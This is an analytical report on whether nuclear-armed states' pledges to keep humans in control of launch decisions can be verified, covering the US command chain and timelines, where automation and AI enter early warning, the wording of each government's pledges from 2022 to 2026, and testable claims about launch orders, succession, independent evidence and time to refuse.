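# Verifying pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions

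## How a nuclear launch decision is made and where automation enters

Several nuclear-armed states have promised that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made this promise jointly in 2022, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle when they met in November 2024. Meanwhile, armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence for intelligence analysis and planning, and the United States is replacing much of the ageing equipment that would warn of a nuclear attack and carry a launch order. No government has offered a way to check its promise, and outsiders such as diplomats from rival states and private researchers have had to take its word.

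Verifying a pledge of human control starts with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3): the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of attack, support the launch decision and carry orders to the forces. The American version has some 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the requirement it has to meet as "always/never": a presidential order must always get through, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without that order. The two requirements conflict because making a system launch more readily usually makes a mistaken launch more likely too.

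### One decision, from sensor to silo

The American launch chain is the best documented. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs it from official documents and interviews with former officials. The chain's planners had a surprise missile attack in mind.

Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines and send the data to ground stations, which forward it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Pentagon's command centre, and Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the US nuclear forces. Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command judge how likely the signal is to be a real attack and report their judgement upward. Ground radars later detect the missiles in flight, if there are any. The system compares two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar, so that a fault in one should not be mistaken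 for an attack.

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the series of scripted conference calls that comes next, in which officers first assess the warning data, then coordinate a response if the signs of attack grow stronger, and finally oversee the sending of orders. A false alarm should be stopped in the first call, as one was in November 1979, when a training tape at NORAD produced a false warning of Soviet attack. Officers convened the threat assessment conference and went no further.

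If the warning still seems credible, the president joins and hears the options. The president alone decides whether to launch. A separate Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority explains that neither the generals nor Congress can overrule the decision, though officers may question whether an order is legal. A military aide carries the "football", a briefcase with communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The president can ask for a different option, but in a crisis planners would only have time to prepare a small one. To give the order, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code confirms the president's identity to the command centre but does not itself launch any weapons.

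The command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the time of launch, and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Launch authorisation consists of the decision and this authenticated order. Crews take sealed codes from a safe and compare them with the message. On a submarine, four people reportedly have to take part in a launch. On land, five crews of two officers each control a squadron of fifty missiles, and each crew votes to launch by turning its keys at the same moment. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if six of the ten officers refused. Turning a key is a positive human action, meaning a deliberate step that a person must take for the order to proceed. Once the missiles have launched, nobody can recall or disarm them.

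### The clock

Public estimates of the timing agree in outline but differ on how long the president has. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, a timeline on the website of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation, gives the shortest estimate and a faster figure for submarines.

| Step | Approximate time | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Flight of a long-range missile from Russia | 30 minutes, or half that from a submarine near the US coast | Congressional Research Service |
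| Satellites detect the launch | Almost at once | Knight-Boyle |
| President could first hear of it | Minutes after launch | Knight-Boyle |
| Radars pick up the missiles | 10 minutes after launch | Knight-Boyle |
| President weighs the options | Under 10 minutes; at best 2–3 | Congressional Research Service; Lewis |
| Command centre sends the order | 1 minute | Knight-Boyle |
| Land-based missiles fire | As little as 2 minutes after crews receive the order | Knight-Boyle |
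| Submarine missiles are ready | 15 minutes after crews receive the order; 12 in the faster estimate | Knight-Boyle; Nuclear Threat Initiative |

In an attack from Russian soil, radars would detect the missiles about 10 minutes after launch, and the warheads would land at about minute 30. Missiles in silos need roughly three minutes to fire after the president's order, so the order would have to come by about minute 27. That leaves at most 17 minutes after the radar report for the calls, the briefing and the identity check. Lewis reaches the much lower figure by subtracting the time needed to confirm that the attack is real. If a submarine fired from close to the coast, the president would have to give the order within about 12 minutes of the enemy launch.

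These numbers apply to one policy, called launch under attack, which means firing the silo-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. A president can also wait, because submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis. When the president starts the process with no attack under way, Knight-Boyle finds no time constraint, and the officers who receive the order could be expected to ask questions. A promise of human control has to hold in all of these cases, but the argument for handing work to machines is mostly about speed, so it is strong only for launch under attack.

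Much less is public about the other states. In Britain the prime minister decides, and also writes sealed letters telling submarine captains what to do if all communications are lost. In France the president decides. In Russia the president also decides, but the defence minister and the chief of the general staff have their own command briefcases, and outsiders are unsure whether either must agree to a launch. China discloses the least. Authority there appears to lie with the top leadership of the Communist Party, acting through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

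### Where software already does the work

Automation has been part of the American chain from the start. Hays traces it to the SAGE air-defence network of the 1950s, whose computers processed radar data and guided interceptors in real time. The early-warning radars that followed used automatic signal processing to separate possible missiles from clutter, which was too hard for operators to do unaided. By the 1970s, satellites were automatically recognizing infrared signatures to tell missile plumes from their background.

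Most of this automation is software that follows rules its programmers wrote, and the same input always gives the same output. Mishra and Reiner (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that missile early warning still uses rule-based software, which identifies a launch and its trajectory, then passes the result to human operators to validate. A machine learning system instead derives its own rule from examples. This difference matters to anyone who has to check the system, because its designers may not be able to predict what it will do with an input unlike any it has processed.

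Machine learning is entering first at the sensor end. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, was developing software for the US Space Force in 2024 that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. Agahi also describes a plan by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, reported in September 2026, to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. NORAD already fuses data with a tool called Pathfinder, which merges input from more than 300 sensors into a single picture. Mishra and Reiner count Pathfinder as part of nuclear early warning, but they describe it as a common picture drawn from military, commercial and government sensors. That description would fit ordinary air defence just as well, which shows how hard it is to say where NC3 stops.

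For later steps in the chain, most of the evidence is about intentions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Hays suggests that AI could help planners adapt strike options during a crisis, and imagines decision-support tools that would model how an adversary might respond to an American move, like a wargame in near real time. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to understand how a conflict might escalate. None of these is a system in service. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses of AI are for now "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to other military and office work, with some progress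 in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3.

The argument for these tools is that clearer, earlier warning would leave a president more of those few minutes to decide. Hays accepts this argument provided that engineers design and operate the tools correctly, but also reports the concern that an automated aid at this stage could make a miscalculation more likely. The same tool could have both effects, because a filter that removed nine of every ten false alarms would also make the remaining one more convincing.

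The proposals for automation do not extend to the decision itself or to sending the order. No nuclear-armed state says it intends to let software choose to use nuclear weapons. Hays notes that designers meant the electronic locks on warheads to slow things down, so that people would have a last chance to intervene.

Sources disagree about how much AI is in NC3 today. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Mishra and Reiner, writing in the same month, say that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* reports that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as AI. Rule-based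 software has been in these systems since the Cold War, while modern machine learning has a small or unproven place in the core systems. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, is more concerned that AI in intelligence systems and conventional forces, well outside NC3, will influence what leaders believe during a crisis, perhaps without their knowing it. An inspection of every computer in the nuclear chain could therefore fail to detect this influence.

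### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves the action. A system with a human on the loop acts by itself unless a person stops it. A fully automated system acts without anyone approving the action or standing by to stop it. This is close to what Cortino and Murphy mean by "autonomous" command and control, in which a system will execute operations without human input.

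Suppose a program matches an incoming attack to a strike plan and drafts the launch message. If the message is sent only if the president enters a code, the president is in the loop. If it is sent after five minutes unless the president cancels it, the president is on the loop. If it is sent without any chance for the president to intervene, the launch is fully automated. No country is known to have built a fully automated system, but the Soviet Union came close with one called Perimeter, and people still argue about how much it left to its crew.

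The labels fit single actions better than whole systems. For sixty years, radars have discarded clutter without a person reviewing each return. That step is fully automated, but the final step in the same chain needs a president and several keys. Whether the discarded returns matter to "human control" depends on which steps before launch the pledge covers. A label can also become inaccurate without any change in the equipment. The Federation of American Scientists points out that operators who defer too readily to a machine, a habit known as automation bias, can end up merely watching decisions they formally make. Cortino and Murphy report that the US government, in a response included in a 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons, argued that "human in the loop" obscures the issue because many weapons in common use already involve very little human interaction.

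### Pledges, transparency and verification

The 2022 and 2024 statements are declaratory pledges, in which a government says publicly what it will or will not do, without a treaty or a means of checking. In a transparency measure, the government also shares information about its forces or practices, although others may have no way to confirm it. For example, the US president's guidance on the use of nuclear weapons is secret, but American law requires the Pentagon to send Congress an unclassified description of it. Hardly anyone who reads the description can compare it with the original.

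Verification means gathering evidence under agreed rules to judge whether a state is keeping a commitment. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, distinguishes two kinds that outsiders often confuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks within a country that its civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. In arms control, states negotiate a verification protocol, ideally in a treaty, and each side then compares what it observes with what the other accepted. Observation can be very intrusive, as under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, as with the worldwide sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests.

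The parties must first agree on what they are looking for. The 1987 treaty covered ground-launched missiles within set ranges, so an inspector who found one knew what it meant. Human control of a launch has no such definition. Two rivals would have to agree on which systems belong to NC3, whether a rule-based warning filter counts as AI, and which acts make up the decision. Panda calls this work "really annoying (and critical)" in a heading, and sees the main obstacles to verification as more political, at home and abroad, than technological. Negotiations on human control have not begun. Cortino and Murphy find no legal framework that binds any nuclear-armed state to keep a human in the loop, so outsiders have to work from governments' own statements and supply the definitions themselves.

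## What each government has promised, word by word

The three Western nuclear powers published the first pledges of human control within five months of one another in 2022. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet that collects nearly all the pledges, traces the idea to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body. In 2021 the commission recommended that the main powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Chris McGuire, who had worked for the commission, took the idea to the White House that year. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast interview, McGuire remembers Pentagon officials finding the proposal weird, and thinks it got into American policy almost because they "had bigger fish to fry".

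### The texts of 2022

Britain published the first of these promises in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 15 June 2022, where it promised to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". It added that this would hold "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves Britain free to put AI into those systems. "Political control" most naturally means that elected leaders, in practice the prime minister, keep authority over the weapons. The strategy does not specify any step in the launch chain that a person must carry out. Elsewhere in the strategy, Britain says it is open to "new reporting or verification mechanisms" for military AI in general, but it attaches none to the nuclear promise.

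Six weeks later, France, the United Kingdom and the United States made their joint pledge in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper dated 29 July. They submitted it to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened in New York on 1 August. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers: these three, Russia and China. The three countries promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

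The sentence begins "consistent with long-standing policy", so the three governments were describing something they believed they already did. The pledge is the seventh of nine risk-reduction measures that they thought the conference might endorse. They discussed "reciprocal and verifiable" treaties in an earlier section, on arms control, and did not link them to the pledge. The paper never mentions artificial intelligence, so the pledge, read literally, applies to any automation, including the rule-based software that has been in warning systems since the Cold War.

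The Pentagon's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a public statement of American nuclear policy released that October, promises a human "in the loop", in all cases, for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". The promise comes at the end of a paragraph about accidental and unauthorised launch that does not mention AI. Unlike the joint paper, the review names the president as the person who decides, and it covers ending nuclear use as well as starting it. It also replaces "human control and involvement" with a human in the loop, which is less exact than it sounds. The Arms Control Association cites a Pentagon definition from 2012, under which a person has to select specific targets and authorise the weapon to engage them. That definition fits firing a missile but is much harder to apply to "informing" a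 decision, where there is no target to engage.

Pranay Vaddi, senior director for arms control at the National Security Council under Biden, recalls in the ChinaTalk interview that Britain and France adopted their versions after the posture review. Both countries published theirs before the review, although American officials may well have drafted their sentence before either text appeared.

The State Department then put the wording into a 2023 draft of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, voluntary guidelines that any government can endorse. Kimball (2026) points out in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the published declaration no longer contains the nuclear clause. Nearly the same wording reappeared in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, the outcome document of a summit on military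 AI in Seoul. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the blueprint, but China did not.

### How the Biden–Xi sentence came about

American officials spent about two years trying to get a matching statement from Beijing, by Vaddi's account. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said publicly that Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", The Japan Times reported. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva the same month. Biden and Xi had no agreement on the point when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, but they had one when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Asked at a briefing whether China's position had changed, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, only contrasted the two meetings and told reporters to "fill in the gaps".

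Each side issued its own account of the meeting, known as a readout, and there is no joint document. The White House (2024) reported that Biden and Xi had affirmed a "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A separate sentence followed about developing military AI in a prudent and responsible way.

China published three versions within a few hours on 17 November. The official readout, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), describes the presidents as "stressing" the need for human control rather than affirming it, and omits the sentence on military AI. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a longer briefing by the ministry's spokesperson published later that day, uses "affirmed", restores the military AI sentence, and lists both statements among the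 "common understandings" the leaders reached. The third version, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), is a two-sentence item from the state news agency Xinhua on the Chinese government's website. It refers to human control, "instead of AI", over the decision.

These differences are small. The important words, "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", are the same in both governments' English readouts, and the spokesperson's version removes most of the doubt about whether China accepted the rest. Xinhua's addition is useful because the sentence does not mention AI in either readout, and only its place in a paragraph about AI shows what the leaders had in mind.

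Two details of the wording matter more for checking the promise. The leaders affirmed a need to maintain human control, whereas the three Western governments had written that they "will" maintain it. The word "maintain" also implies that both countries already had human control in 2024, which neither had shown the other.

### What American officials thought it was worth

Sullivan called the sentence an agreement and "an important step forward", the first statement of its kind by the two countries. The White House transcript also shows that the claim was modest. When a reporter asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan said he did not believe that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He described a longer-term danger, that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces", and the sentence was a place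 to start. Asked whether the incoming Trump administration had given any assurance that it would carry out the agreement, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not."

Vaddi says of the sentence that appeared in both the US and Chinese readouts, "I wouldn't call it an agreement." Vaddi still considers the shared wording a win by the standards of US–China arms control, and thinks it shows that the two governments share an intention. McGuire adds that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

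The officials closest to the Lima statement valued it as diplomacy, and none claimed that it had stopped a Chinese programme or changed an American one. Evidence that China keeps a person at the final step would show that China is keeping its word, but not that the statement had made any difference.

### What Congress put into law

The US defence act for fiscal 2025 became law on 23 December 2024, five weeks after Lima. Its section 1638 is the only one of these texts that a legislature has enacted. AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, reproduces the section in full under the title *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*.

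The section has two parts. The first is a "sense of Congress", an expression of opinion in which Congress welcomes AI in early-warning networks, secure communications and planning, and asks for particular care that the tools do not make critical strategic assets easier to compromise. The second is a statement of policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists the working of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when forces carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

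*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, an announcement by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, calls it the first US policy on AI in nuclear command and control and claims it ensures that final authorisation stays "firmly under human control". Both claims go too far. The posture review had set a policy two years earlier, and section 1638 uses the verb "should" and contains no prohibition, reporting duty or penalty. A Pentagon official who automated a step in the chain would be acting against declared national policy, and Congress could object or cut funds, but the section itself provides no way to stop the work.

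Still, Vaddi thinks the law goes further than the 2022 and 2024 statements in one respect. The phrase "positive human actions" is plural and concerns execution. Vaddi reads it as requiring that a person make any decision to carry out a strike, including one the president has delegated to a regional commander. That reading is reasonable, though Congress did not spell it out. The phrase also fits missile crews turning their keys, which makes section 1638 the text closest to something an inspector could observe.

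### Statements since 2025

China made its next formal statement in an arms control white paper in November 2025. As the Arms Control Association quotes it, China considers it essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and keep control of "all relevant weapons systems", so that nobody can act without authority. The quoted sentence covers more kinds of weapon than the Lima statement, but it does not mention nuclear weapons or the decision to use them. "Ultimate responsibility" is also weaker than control, because a leader can bear responsibility for what an automatic system does.

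India made its pledge in February 2026, when Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Pakistan has come close to making a pledge. In a submission to the United Nations, it noted that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", a principle it "supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse". It is unclear whether Pakistan counts itself as a nuclear-weapon state here, since the term usually refers to the five powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. The fact sheet lists nothing from Israel or North Korea.

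The five recognised powers had another chance to restate their positions at the treaty's 2026 review conference, a few months after the General Assembly, in resolution 80/23, urged nuclear states to publish policies of this kind. In its national report, under a heading on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them, France referred back to the joint commitment of 2022.

Russia had not joined any of the earlier statements. Its national report gives human involvement and judgment "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's top military and political leaders. Kimball quotes a further line in which Russia calls this approach "an immutable constant". A "decisive role" for people leaves room for machines to have a role too, and the report does not tie the human role to any particular act. In a submission to the United Nations in December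 2024, Russia accepted human control as an important constraint on weapons that use AI, but opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, on the grounds that they have no clear definition in international law. That objection is fair, but it would also suit a state that did not want to be bound by a definition.

The American report, which the Trump administration issued in May 2026, keeps most of Biden's sentence but drops the words "all actions critical to". The United States now promises always to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing" any presidential decision to start or end nuclear use. The administration may have cut the words only for length. But the 2022 version required a person for every critical action, while the 2026 version could allow just one person in the whole process of informing the president. Someone checking the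 2022 promise would have to go through the warning and planning systems one action at a time. For the 2026 promise, it might be enough to find one officer who reviews the final picture.

The Pentagon's terms may also be changing. Its 2012 definition of a human in the loop comes from its directive on autonomy in weapon systems. Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the department 90 days to update that directive, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026).

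### Have Washington and Beijing kept the 2024 sentence?

Neither government has withdrawn the joint sentence. The United States has also reaffirmed its own, longer pledge. Vaddi cites a Pentagon spokesperson who confirmed in 2026 that the department still requires a human in the loop for every decision on nuclear use. That confirmation does not show that the two governments would repeat the joint sentence together.

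Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that they could reaffirm the commitment and perhaps go further. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) reported that the White House account of the summit dealt mainly with economic ties, while the Chinese account stressed a broad strategic understanding. The association's fact sheet, last reviewed in July 2026, still lists only one joint US–China statement, from the Lima meeting, and finds no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety at a second summit, in Washington in September.

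The closest thing to a successor came from their third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) has the fullest quotation. "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," Bessent told CNBC, adding that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". SI stands for superintelligence, the administration's preferred name for advanced AI.

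A nuclear strike is a major military action, so on its face the Shenzhen understanding includes the Lima one and extends it to conventional war. In other ways it is weaker:

- "Involved" is a lower standard than "control". A human who is merely on the loop is still involved.
- Nobody has defined SI. Trump disclosed that the leaders had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator. If the term covers only the most advanced systems, a simple rule-based launch program would fall outside the understanding.
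- Bessent's words are a television interview by a finance minister. The Lima sentence was in both governments' official readouts.

More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The first three-way meeting between Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin, held in Shenzhen, produced general language on nuclear risks but no specific steps, according to EconoTimes' *Trump's Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026). On this evidence, the US and Chinese governments have broadened the subject of the 2024 sentence and loosened its wording, and they have not jointly repeated its reference to nuclear weapons.

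### The texts compared

The table sets out what each text covers on its wording alone. "Silent" means that the quoted pledge does not address the point.

| Text | What people must control | Who must be human | Does it cover ending nuclear use? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government strategy, June 2022 | The weapons; no steps named | Political leaders, by implication | Silent, though "at all times" might include it | No |
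| US–UK–French working paper, July 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Unspecified | Not by name; "decisions concerning" use might include it | No |
| *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, October 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | The president decides; otherwise "a human" | Yes | No |
| Biden–Xi readouts, November 2024 | The decision alone | Unspecified | Silent | No |
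| Section 1638, December 2024 | Execution of the decision | The president decides; others act | Silent | Enacted in law, as a statement of policy with no means of enforcement |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "Relevant weapons systems" | "Human beings" | Silent | No |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons | Unspecified | Silent | No |
| US national report, May 2026 | Informing and executing the decision | The president decides; otherwise "a human" | Yes | No |
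| Russian national report, 2026 | The "field of nuclear weapons" | Top leaders oversee; otherwise unspecified | Silent | No |
| French national report, 2026 | As in the 2022 working paper | As in 2022 | As in 2022 | No |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026, as Bessent described it | Military decisions that involve "SI" | "Humans" | Silent | No |

### What the difference in wording means

Suppose a nuclear state installs three new programs. One uses machine learning to decide which satellite detections to pass on to the warning teams. Another ranks strike options for the president. The third turns the president's choice into a launch order and transmits it, with no officer in between.

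The 2022 joint wording covers all three programs, because the first two help inform the decision and the last one executes it. Each needs human control and involvement if its work counts as "critical". Section 1638 clearly applies only to the last program, and Congress encourages the use of AI in warning and planning. The Biden–Xi sentence restricts none of the three, because a president who has seen only what the filter let through and picked the option at the top of the list has still made the decision. Either state could automate every step before and after the decision without breaking the promise it made in Lima.

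The United States and China have therefore made different promises, even though their leaders endorsed the same sentence. To show that it is keeping its promise, Washington would have to account for its warning and planning software, while Beijing would have to account only for the final decision and whatever the white paper means by "relevant weapons systems." The difference matters in practice because AI is being introduced mainly in the systems that inform decisions. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, Richard Correll, told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission and help it interpret vast amounts of data. The 2022 wording covers that work wherever the results inform a president's decision, but the 2024 wording does not.

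The broader promise is harder to interpret. Software that discards radar clutter already determines which signals can reach the president. If that filtering is "critical to informing" the decision, and if control means a person approving each result, the three Western governments were breaking their pledge on the day they made it. They evidently did not think so, since they called the pledge long-standing policy. Either they do not consider the filtering critical, or they think designing the filter and checking its output counts as human involvement. A machine learning filter could pass the same test, in which case the pledge would restrain very little at the warning stage.

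McGuire, who promoted the American sentence, reads it narrowly. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong", arguing that AI will have to be throughout the system and that the point is that "pressing the button must stay with the president". This reading is close to the Lima wording, but it does not explain why the posture review includes the word "informing". An outsider can reasonably hold the United States to what it published, though they should expect American officials to answer with something like McGuire's version.

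The posture review also covers decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, but it is unclear whether that includes the strikes in between. McGuire expects that "all bets are off" after the first nuclear launches, and that AI might by then be making some decisions about further use. Vaddi imagines a president approving a general plan, and autonomous weapons already in the region then finding and hitting their targets without further approval, but stresses that no American nuclear delivery system works this way now. If one did, the joint 2022 wording would probably apply to each strike, because it covers all decisions "concerning nuclear weapons employment". The president's first approval might be enough to satisfy the posture review.

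Most of the texts are also vague about which human must decide. Only the American ones name the president, though Britain's "political control" suggests an elected leader. A colonel with delegated authority would satisfy the Biden–Xi sentence. A leader might even satisfy it by switching on a system in advance that would fire automatically if the capital were destroyed, because the leader could claim to have already made the decision.

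## Turning the promise into claims that can be checked

Most of the pledges are too vague to say with confidence whether a state has broken them. Saltini (2025) warns in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* that even if all five recognised nuclear powers declared that humans have the final say, there would be "no simple way to verify this". One reason is secrecy, and another is that an inspector can examine a circuit, a rulebook or a training record but can't examine "human control" directly.

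States have yet to spell out which actions must stay under human control, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Four claims cover most of what people seem to mean by human control of a nuclear launch.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
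|---|---|---|
| Launch order: no valid launch order can arise without positive human action | Designs and tests showing that the equipment cannot complete an order until a person enters a code or turns a key | A computer that stores everything it needs to produce a valid order; a maintenance mode that skips the human step |
| Succession: no standing arrangement hands the decision to a machine if leaders are killed or cut off | Succession rules that name a person at every level; backup links that can relay an order but not create one | A device that releases codes or orders when it detects explosions or loses contact with the leadership |
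| Independent evidence: the person deciding can see evidence that did not pass through the same AI system | A map of data flows with a separate route from at least one sensor; exercises in which staff catch errors planted in the AI's output | A single merged display; staff who cannot interpret anything else |
| Refusal: that person has the time and authority to refuse | Timed exercises that leave minutes to think; rules that protect people who refuse | A timer that lets the launch proceed if nobody answers; penalties for refusing |

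### What each claim requires

The launch-order claim is the closest to something an engineer could test. An order is valid if the crews and their equipment would accept it. In the American system, the codes that make an order valid come from the command centre, so a program with access to them could produce a valid order without any instruction from the president. An inspector would therefore have to trace where the codes are kept, as well as what the president does. Locks on the weapons only partly solve this problem. Su and colleagues mention permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without a prescribed code, but these locks would also accept the right code from a program.

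The claim in the table requires a person to act before a valid order exists. A weaker version requires only that a person act somewhere in the chain. American missile crews turning their keys would satisfy it even if software had written and sent the order. Section 1638 of the 2025 US defence act, which refers to "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision, is closer to the weaker version.

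The succession claim rules out an automatic launch system that a leader switches on in advance, but it allows a state to delegate the decision to other people. Britain's sealed letters would satisfy the claim, because a prime minister writes them and a submarine captain reads them and acts. The Soviet Perimeter system is harder to classify because its crew's role is disputed.

States have a motive to build such systems. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. A government that expects to lose its leaders in the first minutes of a war might find that attractive. The succession claim is harder to prove than the launch-order claim because it covers everything the state owns. An inspector could examine the whole declared command system, find no automatic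 trigger, and still not know whether an undeclared system has one. Inspection therefore could not completely prove the claim, although a single authentic document could disprove it.

The independent-evidence claim builds on the American practice of comparing infrared and radar data. The comparison protects a decision-maker only if both results reach that person separately. If one AI system merges the two streams and displays a single assessment, an error in that step affects everything on the screen.

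Evidence from outside the system can come from an officer's knowledge as well as from sensors. In 1983 Oko, the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, malfunctioned and falsely indicated an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because the system showed only a handful of missiles and he expected a real first strike to be much larger. That expectation came from training and general knowledge, and an officer who had learned the job entirely from the software's assessments might not have had it.

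The time available for a refusal differs greatly between countries. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said that in the May 2025 conflict with India, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. A person making that judgement would be in the loop but would barely have time to read a message.

An American president has full authority, so the question is whether there is enough time to use it. For the officers who assess the warning, authority is also in question, including whether they may hold back a report that the software rates as nearly certain, and what would happen to their careers if they did. The kind of forces a country has also matters, because a leader who expects to lose every missile within half an hour has much less freedom to refuse than one whose submarines would survive.

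The launch-order and succession claims are about how a system is built. Its design stays the same until somebody changes it, and an engineer with enough access could test it outside a crisis. The independent-evidence and refusal claims depend partly on design, because they require a second data route and a procedure that allows refusal, but they depend mostly on what people do. A diagram can show that a second route exists without showing that anyone would check it with ten minutes left to decide. Behaviour also changes with training, fatigue and fear, and staff will probably be most careful when they know an inspector is present. Nobody can stage a real nuclear attack to observe how staff respond, so the available evidence comes from other tasks.

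### How often people give way to a machine

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they each did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. They gave an answer, received advice in most rounds, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser was described as fully tested, and whether the advice was right.

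Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, people with a little background in AI relied on it most. They changed their answers in an estimated 25% of rounds, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and people who had done badly during practice changed their answers more often than people who had done well.

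These figures measure reliance rather than error, because changing an answer is right when the advice is correct. The fieldwork also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the participants were members of the public.

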